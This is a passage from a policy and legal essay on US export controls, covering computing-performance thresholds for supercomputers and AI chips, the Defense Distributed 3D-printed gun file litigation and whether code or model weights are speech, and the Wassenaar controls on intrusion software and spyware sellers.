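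Officials could have closed the gap by controlling the network equipment too. McLoughlin and Fergusson record a proposal to restrict switches, interface cards and fibre optics, and the objection that other countries sold the same equipment cheaply. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he instead favoured ending the controls on computers and was keeping them only because a statute required it. Two years later the Bush administration lifted controls on most exports of general-purpose microprocessors, except those to military users in countries such as China and to states it listed as supporting terrorism.

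The MTOPS limits were circumvented, and officials revised them so often that they no longer meant much. But the control did not spread to neighbouring products as a result.

### The formula of 2006

BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance on 24 April 2006. The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which most scientific simulation needs. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 if it is not. The exporter then adds the results to get a total in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

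BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through examples. An ordinary processor running at 2.6 GHz and completing two operations per cycle has a peak rate of 0.0052 teraflops, which the weighting reduces to 0.00156. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scores 1.6, about twice the limit of 0.75. A cluster of 256 ordinary servers joined by Ethernet, with 1,024 processors of the same speed, scores 0.00624 because only one server counts toward the score, however many the buyer connects.

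BIS had therefore stopped trying to control ordinary clusters. It set the limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters were already on the TOP500, the list of the world's fastest computers. The remaining control covered machines with networks their makers had designed specially for them, and few firms could supply such machines.

### The Xeon denial of 2015

The best-known later case did not depend on a speed limit. According to Intel's statement to The Register (2015), the Commerce Department told the company in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer. Intel applied, and Commerce refused.

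In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. It did so because officials believed China used NUDT's Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers in work on nuclear explosives (BIS, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). Exporters then needed a licence to send the four organisations anything subject to the EAR.

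Tianhe-2 was then the fastest computer in the world. NUDT had planned to upgrade it in 2015 with Intel's next Xeon Phi, an accelerator that does the heavy arithmetic alongside a machine's main processors. Slides by the NUDT researcher Wang in *exascale road in China* show that NUDT switched to its own accelerator and had the upgrade ready at the end of 2017. According to TOP500, the new parts raised the machine's score on the standard speed test from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second). The denial seems to have delayed this project by about two years.

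Critics of the denial often cite another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in June 2016 at 93 petaflops with Chinese processors. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) thought the denial probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timing, because its builders had already planned to use those chips, but he thought it had made China work harder on its own designs. Jack Dongarra, an editor of the TOP500 list, agreed in an interview with the supercomputing conference SC16 (2016), though he noted that TaihuLight's memory was slow. On a test that moves a lot of data, TaihuLight reached 0.3 per cent of its theoretical peak, against 1.1 per cent for Tianhe-2.

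The denial did much less to stop sales of Intel's ordinary processors. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that NUDT kept getting the latest Xeons through shell companies. In 2019 BIS added four aliases that NUDT had used since 2015, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. A control on named users is weak when thousands of other customers can buy the same server chip.

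### AI chips from 2022

In October 2022 BIS returned to a performance threshold and stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers in China. According to CSIS, a chip needed a licence if it could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data, so the second condition singled out chips built for that work. Game console processors, which work alone, remained uncontrolled.

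The figure of 300 trillion is for operations on 16-bit numbers. The underlying measure, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, and takes the highest result. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same product, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format.

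In 2006 BIS dropped calculations on low-precision numbers, which AI models use almost exclusively, from its formula for computer performance because counting them had "no offsetting benefit to national security".

Nvidia soon had a chip that the rule did not cover. The A800 was an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing speed unchanged. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added lower limits for data-centre chips, based partly on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones.

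Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, fell just below the new lines.

| Chip | Speed on 8-bit numbers × 8 | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 661 × 8 | about 5,290 | Controlled from late 2023 |
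| RTX 4090 D (gaming card) | 588 × 8 | about 4,700 | Below the line |

For most data-centre chips the lower limit was a TPP of 2,400, but for chips with a density of 3.2 or more it was 1,600. The 1,600 limit did not apply to the H20, which has an area of about 814 square millimetres and therefore a density of only 2.9.

The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had escaped the 2022 controls because its connections were slow. Once BIS dropped the connection test, the card was over the limit. BIS let exporters send such cards to China if they notified it first, and Nvidia brought out the slightly slower 4090 D. There was some reason to control gaming cards. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, cite reports that Chinese firms were using them for AI. They add that Nvidia's software had stopped the 4090 from exchanging data directly with other cards, until a start-up released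 a modified driver in 2024 that removed the restriction.

In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 through a letter to Nvidia that cited the chip's memory and connection speeds, but that summer it agreed to license the chip. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of refusal for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Companies still needed a licence for chips with a TPP above 4,800, but they now had a real chance of getting one for chips up to about four times as powerful.

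Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the 4,800 threshold in the rule of 19 November 2026. The rule extends the licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but excludes many American companies there. It also applies TPP to remote computing, with a limit of 12 million for a data centre's Chinese customers, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. In 2025, BIS tried a similar threshold for AI models, set at 10^26 training operations.

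### What a delay is worth

A limit that officials have to keep revising may still be useful if it delays a rival. There is some evidence that the computer limits did this in the 1990s. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from 1998, found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 decision to loosen the limits relied on a study with too little evidence that exports of such computers could not be controlled. Officials may have given up some of the delay earlier than they needed to.

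The value of a delay depends on the task. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and by 2000 a single mass-market processor was more than three times as fast. Once a rival has enough computing power for a fixed task like that, controls no longer delay it. But AI developers compete to train better models than each other, and the amount of computing they need keeps growing, so a fixed limit becomes stricter with time. The A100 exceeded the limit by 4 per cent, while its successor, the H100, had more than three times the permitted performance. This is a good argument for a threshold on AI chips, but only while officials resist raising it, and the licensing change of January 2026 loosened the controls.

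Gupta and colleagues think the chip thresholds are futile. Their main evidence is that the Chinese company Tencent trained a leading open-weight model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, with software that made better use of slower chips. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's. Tencent's success proves that a developer can train a strong model on permitted chips. But the same arithmetic takes more chips or more time on H20s than on H100s, so the limit may still have hindered Tencent.

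A more serious threat to the delay is that Chinese manufacturers could take over the customers Nvidia loses and use the money to catch up. CSIS considers this reasoning sound but incomplete, because the government also restricted the software for designing advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials had stopped controlling ordinary clusters because anyone could buy the parts, but they could extend controls to design software because only a handful of companies, most of them American, supplied it.

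## Gun design files and the right to publish

A file that anyone can copy is much harder to restrict than software that only a few companies sell. The longest legal fight over whether export law can apply to such a file began with the design for a plastic pistol.

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small Texas company led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot gun that anyone with a 3D printer can make. The gun has no serial number, so police cannot trace it. Within days the State Department told the company to take down ten sets of gun files until officials had decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* explains that the demand came from the State Department rather than the domestic gun agency because files on the internet can cross borders, so the department treated posting them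 as an export. Prosecutors had used the same theory against Phil Zimmermann's encryption program but never tested it in court.

Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The company then asked for official rulings on its files. The Department took almost two years to answer, and by then the company had sued.

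### Five years without a ruling on speech

Defense Distributed asked the courts to let it publish while its case went on. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one, leaving the restriction in place. The majority reasoned that if it allowed publication and the government later won, the files would stay online for good, whereas the company would only have been delayed if it was kept from publishing and later won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech, so the headline in Popular Science overstates the ruling.

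Judge Jones, dissenting, thought the Department had imposed a prior restraint. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a 2026 article in a University of Richmond law journal, criticises the majority for passing over the licensing scheme's main defect, that officials had unchecked discretion and few procedural limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged the Supreme Court to reverse the decision without a full hearing. The Court declined to take the case in a one-line order on 8 January 2018 (*Defense Distributed v. Dep't of State*).

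The majority was right that publication is irreversible, but this is true of everything people publish, including the secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court let newspapers print in 1971. If irreversibility were enough to decide the early stage of a case, the government could win that stage whenever it tried to block a publication, and in this case the early stage lasted until the parties settled.

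In June 2018 the State Department settled with the company, agreeing to let it publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its costs. Officials were already planning to move most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's list. The files went back online in late July, and within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the State Department's decision to allow publication, at the request of a group of states. In November 2019 he struck the decision down because the Department had not given Congress the required notice or properly explained its reversal.

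### The line drawn in 2020

On 23 January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments published two rules that moved most civilian firearms, with their software and technology, from the ITAR to the EAR. BIS wrote that it was not deregulating these items. An exporter would still need authorisation to send such a gun to any country or to release the related technology to a foreign person in the United States.

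The move created a problem for gun files. Under the EAR, published information falls outside the rules, so a company could have freed a controlled file by posting it. BIS's 2018 proposal had no answer to this. The final rule added one in section 734.7(c), which keeps some files under the EAR even after publication. As eCFR gives the current text, a file stays controlled if it meets all of these conditions:

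- It is software or technology for producing a listed firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism).
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format such as AMF or G-code.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment.

A published drawing, an assembly guide or a history of the Liberator does not meet the last condition, so anyone may export it. Nor does a file for a magazine meet the first. The clause also mentions only posting on the internet, which leaves an odd gap. Defense Distributed once gave out files at a public library in Austin, and the clause does not obviously cover a memory stick on a library shelf.

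BIS named both G-code and AMF, so it treated a file as "ready" even when one automatic step remains. G-code is a list of movements for the machine to make. AMF only describes a shape, and a program called a slicer has to turn that shape into movements before anything can print.

More than twenty states sued again, and a second judge in Seattle kept the files, but not the guns, under the ITAR. The Ninth Circuit overturned his order in April 2021. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department adds to or removes from the Munitions List. The same bar had helped defeat Philip Karn's challenge over his encryption diskette. The files moved to Commerce's control on 26 May, when the ruling took effect, according to the Federal Register (2021).

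The clause has affected Defense Distributed, the most closely watched publisher, which now screens visitors to its website, sends files over encrypted connections and refuses people outside the United States. The clause has done much less to limit the spread of the files. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) refers to "millions of downloads" after the company published in 2012–2013 and again in 2018. That is a litigant's own figure, but even a hundredth of it would make the designs impossible to recall. People outside American jurisdiction also make new designs. In 2020 a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine built largely from printed parts, and rebels in Myanmar later manufactured it.

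People got around this boundary, mostly before BIS drew it. The clause does not extend to ordinary 3D printers and slicers, although both are needed to make the gun and a government worried about loopholes might have restricted them. There is some pressure to restrict printers at state level, where New York legislators have proposed background checks for people who buy printers capable of making guns.

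### Functional code in the courts

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing to the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a component. The law is broader than the federal clause because it covers design files as well as machine-ready ones, and magazines as well as frames.

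The company's challenge reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and two other states, which ruled unanimously for the state on 12 February 2026. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) reprints the opinion. Judge Krause separated two questions that people often confuse. A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code at all. If it does, the court must examine the restriction and decide whether the amendment protects the code against it. She held that code with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not covered.

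To decide whether code is protected speech, a court should look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score from *Junger*, the encryption case in the Sixth Circuit, because playing a score is always expressive and running a program often is not. She noted that being instructive doesn't make an act expressive, since a bank robbery could also teach people how to rob a bank. She thought a closer comparison was aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information.

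Krause did not decide that gun files are unprotected. The company had listed file types without explaining what each one did or conveyed, and had declined a chance to amend its complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if judges find it expressive enough.

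In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that conveys ideas, and what the code can do matters later, when the government justifies its rule. Under Krause's approach, the publisher must first prove that the code is expressive, and if it can't, the government need not justify its rule. This difference would also matter in a challenge to a federal export rule. The company also says that its files "do not self-execute", since a person must add software, hardware and judgment. That is also true of most programs, so it would make a weak boundary.

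A federal court in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks later, in a suit by CTRLPew, another distributor of gun files. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reports that California had sued CTRLPew for sharing gun blueprints. The Florida court refused temporary relief because CTRLPew, like Defense Distributed, had pleaded too few facts about its files. The docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition, but filed a response on 25 November after the Court asked for one. By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

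### Whether model weights are speech

All of these cases are hard to apply to model weights, because no programmer writes the weights and nobody can read an idea from a list of several hundred billion numbers.

Those who want strong protection base their argument on what a model's numbers are used for. One essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a claim to be pure speech. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give.

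Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes the opposite case. It argues that a limit on transmitting weights targets what they enable people to do, since weights generally express nothing. Courts have upheld similar limits on source code, which is far more expressive. The law professor Peter Salib goes further and denies that a model's answers are protected speech. A model can produce countless opinions that neither its makers nor its users have thought of or endorsed, so on his view no protected speaker is communicating. He allows weaker protection for models as tools that, like loudspeakers, help people speak and listen. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that its chatbot's output was speech.

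Barthold and Salib disagree about whether a model's answers are speech, but an export control on weights restricts the weights, not the answers. Even if every answer is speech, the weights could be closer to a printing press. They would still have some protection, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. But the claim that weights are pure speech looks too strong. The better, narrower argument for coverage is that researchers send each other weights to study how models work, which under Krause's factors is an expressive use, or at least close to one. A company that downloads the same file to run a help desk has no such claim. A public posting serves both groups, and the Third Circuit's test does not easily settle whether it is covered.

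Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, provides a model. The censor must decide quickly, go to court and bear the burden of proof, and prompt judicial review must be available. Later cases also require clear standards for refusing permission.

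Export licensing offers little of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, though people can still bring constitutional claims. The gun case supports Vagle's position, because an official deadline would have spared both sides a two-year wait for a classification.

The strongest objection is that the Constitution may not require most of these safeguards. In a 2002 case about permits for large events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that a licensing scheme that ignores the content of speech needs clear standards and effective court review, but not the rest of the *Freedman* rules. A control based on what weights can do might well count as such a scheme. The extra safeguards would then be a policy choice with a drawback, since BIS would have to prove a model's dangers in court, perhaps with classified evidence and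 before it had finished testing. A public release approved by mistake also can't be undone, whereas a wrong refusal can be reversed on appeal.

People who see weights as pure speech have the opposite complaint, that good procedures don't stop a rule from being a prior restraint. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, so even a scheme with every safeguard might fail.

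Vagle's proposal holds up reasonably well against both objections because it guards against the possibility that weights turn out to be speech. In that case, a scheme with safeguards has a better chance of surviving than one without them. The government loses some speed and secrecy if weights turn out not to be speech. BIS is also used to deadlines from its reviews of encryption products.

### Testing "ready to run" on AI files

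The gun clause suggests a possible boundary for AI. Officials could control a published file only if someone can put it into generally available equipment and get the dangerous result with little further work. The table applies this test to three kinds of AI file and, for comparison, a gun file.

| File | What the recipient must still supply | Ready to run? |
|---|---|---|
| G-code for a pistol frame | A printer and plastic | Yes |
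| Weights, with a file describing the architecture | Enough chips and a free framework | Yes |
| Training code | Data, a large cluster, time, and people who can fix failures | No, although the program itself runs |
| Research paper | All of that, and someone to write the code | No |

Weights pass the test, though the equipment to run them can be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip typically holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. Users can rent these chips by the hour, so the weights are about as ready to use as a design file that needs a machine tool few people have at home.

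But being ready to run does not make weights dangerous. A gun file produces one object, which an inspector can identify, while the same weights can translate a letter, write a program or perhaps help someone make a pathogen. BIS could borrow the clause's wording about readiness, but it would also need a measure of what a model can do, which the gun rules lack. Without that measure, the test would cover every small model that a student posts online.

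A developer could also post the weights without the architecture file, and a stranger could post that file a day later. Neither upload would be ready to run alone. Officials classed Daniel Bernstein's encryption program as a munition even though it was similarly incomplete. For AI, they could count a file as ready if only a trivial step remains, as BIS did with AMF files. Courts would probably accept some vagueness in that test. Defense Distributed complained that a file one programmer "may use" is useless to another, and Krause answered that juries decide such technical questions every day.

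The comparison with guns fails for training code. The gun clause is aimed at files that an amateur could use, and an amateur would need much more than training code to produce a finished model. Export controls on AI are aimed mainly at foreign governments and laboratories, some of which already have the data, the cluster and the engineers. For them, a leading laboratory's training code might be worth more than one set of its weights, because they could use it again for the next model. A "ready to run" rule would therefore leave out something that matters to the most capable rivals. That may be an acceptable drawback in a rule that keeps officials out of ordinary programming.

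The test works best on research papers, because a paper is not ready to run and is the kind of publication that courts protect most firmly. Even the State Department backed down over Bernstein's paper. AI agents that can write working code from a description are narrowing the gap between a paper and a program, much as scanners did for printed encryption code. If officials responded by treating a detailed paper as nearly ready to run, they would again be licensing academic writing.

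Applying the test to weights would also reverse the present rule, under which open-weight models usually fall outside the EAR. The test could work only before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. BIS wrote its gun clause seven years after the Liberator went online. A similar clause for weights would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

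## Intrusion software and security research

A gun file is dangerous because of what a buyer can make with it. The dangerous part of a hacking tool is often an explanation of how to break into a device. The device's manufacturer needs that explanation to fix the fault, so a badly worded control can stop the people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 revealed that governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck 2018) describes how Britain and France responded by getting two new kinds of product added to the Wassenaar lists in December 2013. The first was equipment for searching the internet traffic of a whole city or country. That entry covered only products that performed every function in a long description, and it drew few complaints. The second was a group of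 items related to "intrusion software", and the United States took eight years to adopt a rule controlling them.

### What the 2013 entries covered

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reprints the two-part definition of intrusion software. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that the device runs instructions from outside. Many exploits (code that uses a flaw to get into a device) meet this definition, as does the spyware that police put on a suspect's phone.

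The Wassenaar states did not put intrusion software itself on the list. A control on it would have been awkward, because antivirus companies constantly send each other samples of malicious code across borders. The states listed the items around it instead, and these became three entries in the American proposal:

- **4A005** covered equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
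- **4D004** covered software specially designed for the same purposes.
- **4E001.c** covered technology required to develop intrusion software.

Remote Control System, made by the Italian company Hacking Team, was typical of the products the control was aimed at. An officer used a console to choose a target, send an exploit to the target's phone and read what the spyware sent back. 4D004 covered the console but not the spyware on the phone, though a customer had little use for either alone.

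Security companies sell similar consoles for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses. Symantec and FireEye, two large security firms, complained that the definition of intrusion software covered defensive products, because these often hook into other programs and change how they run. An early analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, expressed doubt that governments could write rules that caught spyware such as the German product FinFisher without also catching automatic updaters and information about flaws.

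### A bug report as an export

The technology entry did the most damage. Suppose an engineer in Texas finds a flaw in a router and emails the manufacturer in Munich. She describes where the flaw is and includes a short exploit to prove that an attacker could use it. She also explains how she got the exploit past the router's protections, because otherwise the company might dismiss the flaw as harmless.

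The control list did not include the location of a software flaw or the exploit itself, although the exploit counts as intrusion software. An explanation of how to develop the exploit fell under 4E001.c, which covers information for developing intrusion software. Under the rule that BIS proposed in 2015, a researcher in the United States would have needed a licence to send that explanation to Germany. She would also have needed one to discuss it with a French colleague in the same office if he had no green card, because that would be a deemed export.

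She could have avoided the licence by posting everything on a public website, since published information falls outside the EAR, but criminals could then have learned of the flaw before the company fixed it. The rule therefore required a licence for responsible disclosure but not for publication, which was more dangerous.

### The proposal of May 2015

The rule BIS proposed on 20 May 2015 was considerably stricter than the Wassenaar text. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost the only exceptions were for work on behalf of the US government. Many penetration-testing products contain encryption, and companies had been exporting them under licence exception ENC. The proposal would have removed that exception but kept the encryption review, so companies would have needed both a licence and an encryption review.

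BIS promised to treat some recipients favourably, including many American subsidiaries and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it would have presumed refusal for items that had or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Applicants would also have had to hand over relevant source code if BIS asked for it. In the proposal, BIS stated that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which covers much of the work security companies do.

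BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. According to BIS's *Information Security Controls: Cybersecurity Items* (2021), commenters objected that the entries covered more than their drafters intended and described the technology wrongly, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the technology entry could cripple research. BIS tried to calm the critics with 32 answers to common questions, but these set off more objections, according to *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would try to have the entries removed from the Wassenaar list.

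Some of this opposition was commercial, because sellers of penetration-testing tools stood to lose easy access to foreign customers. The European Union had also put the intrusion entries on its own list by 2015, and European security research did not collapse. But there were some signs of harm. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate phone exploits, because it was unsure how Japan's version of the rules applied. The opposition from human rights and internet freedom groups, which Hinck notes, is better evidence that the proposal overreached, because similar groups had campaigned for spyware controls in the first place.

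### The exemptions of 2017

The United States could not repair the text alone, because the Wassenaar lists change only by consensus. In December 2016 its delegation, which included security experts, failed to persuade the other 40 members. It succeeded a year later. The Hill published an account by one of those experts, Katie Moussouris, who wrote that the team had worked to prevent unintended consequences for the internet's defences. The members agreed on three main changes:

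- The phrase "command and control" replaced "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software. A tool that merely exchanges data with malicious code in order to study it was now more clearly outside the entry.
- Software that only provides basic updates and upgrades came off the list.
- The technology entries no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). It had considered the threat to disclosure a bigger problem than the issues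 the industry complained about more loudly.

The engineer in Texas can now send her whole email to Munich. The same explanation is still controlled if she sends it to a foreign broker who buys flaws for intelligence agencies. The boundary now depends on who receives the information and why, as well as on what it is. This is a sensible way to separate two activities that use identical material, though the exporter must know something about the recipient.

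The exemption also may not cover two researchers in different countries who want to work out together whether a flaw is exploitable before reporting it to the manufacturer, because neither is responsible for fixing it. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that routine sharing with people who have no such responsibility falls outside the exemption. They add that much of what researchers share, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, was never on the list, and that work intended for publication may qualify as fundamental research. The members also did not change the broad definition of intrusion software.

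### Licence exception ACE

BIS published an American rule almost four years later, in October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022), and BIS revised it that May. The rule added the three entries, with their 2017 changes, to the US list. It also reversed the approach of 2015 by creating licence exception ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports". Exporters can now send these items to most of the world without a licence, and need one mainly for particular countries and customers. The table simplifies the conditions in force in August 2026, which eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out.

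| Recipient | Does ACE cover the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran or Cuba | No |
| Government users from a longer list of countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia | No, with narrow exceptions for a few places such as Taiwan |
| Private users in China, Russia and some other countries | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the user is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or medical institution |
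| Most other users | Yes |

Even if an export meets every other condition, ACE does not apply when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. For example, a seller needs no licence to export penetration-testing software to a firm in Brazil, but loses the exception if it learns that the firm plans to break into a competitor's network.

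"Government user" includes telephone companies, airports and other such bodies in which a government holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares. In an example from BIS, an American security professional plans to train a corporate partner's defenders in a country like China. ACE covers the partner's own staff, but the trainer needs a licence because a few local officials and their technical consultants will also attend.

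The 2017 technology exemption is broader than ACE because it applies to any recipient. If the router's manufacturer were a Chinese state company, the engineer could still send it her explanation. But she would need a licence to send the company a 4D004 tool for delivering exploits, even to help it fix the flaw.

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each transaction that it would help only a narrow set of exporters. That seems to understate ACE's coverage, since most private customers outside the listed countries qualify, but it is a fairer complaint about the work of checking. BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 new licence applications a year and that the paperwork would cost $2,520. That cost excludes the time companies spend finding out whether they need to apply. BIS had no export data for the new entries, so it guessed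 that they would account for 50 of the 170 applications.

The new entries affect fewer products than they seem to. BIS left penetration-testing software with working encryption under the older encryption entries, so its sellers can keep using ENC. Published tools and exploits remain outside the EAR. Since the repair, the boundary has held despite researchers' complaints. The text of ACE has not changed since May 2022, and BIS has not extended the control to exploits themselves or to general programming tools.

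### The effect on spyware sellers

BIS's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021) presented the rule as a measure against surveillance. But the best-known spyware companies were in Israel, Italy, Germany and Greece, and an American licence requirement has little effect on a company that writes and sells its software elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists matter more because other governments adopt them, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the arrangement has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement.

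The European record is mixed. In autumn 2014 Italy suspended Hacking Team's exports, citing human rights concerns. It then gave way to lobbying, lifted the freeze, and in 2015 gave the company a broad export licence. That July, hackers published the company's internal emails, which showed dealings with repressive governments, including Sudan's. Italy withdrew the licence only after the leak, the following spring. Germany offers a better case for the entry. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The group had become insolvent in 2022, during the investigation. The charges came years after the alleged sale, but prosecutors would have had a much weaker case without the entry.

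The European Union tried another approach in 2021, in Article 5 of its revised dual-use regulation. The article covers surveillance products that are not on the control list but were specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data. An exporter needs a licence if national authorities say such a product may be intended for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a use is intended through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

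This wording is much safer for researchers, because it concerns spying on people rather than getting past a device's protections. It is weaker against a dishonest seller, because it relies on the seller to investigate its own customer and report the result. It also leaves the decision with national governments, and a government that wants a sale to go ahead can approve it under either kind of rule. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece issued export licences to Intellexa, the seller of the Predator spyware. Greece later admitted that one of the destinations was Madagascar.

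The United States also acted against specific companies in November 2021, when BIS put the Israeli firms NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) says the listing carries a presumption of denial. The listing restricts what the firms can buy from American suppliers, not what they sell, but its indirect effects were larger. Within weeks a credit-rating agency warned that NSO might default on its debts, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. Israel already followed the Wassenaar lists, and according to Hinck it had loosened its licensing in 2016.

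Some of NSO's trouble came from lawsuits by WhatsApp and Apple. The company also survived, and American investors bought it in 2025. Still, the listing probably put more pressure on NSO in a month than the Wassenaar entry had in eight years. The weakness of a listing is that it applies only to the companies it names, and the people who run them can start new ones, much as China's National University of Defense Technology used shell companies to buy Intel processors.

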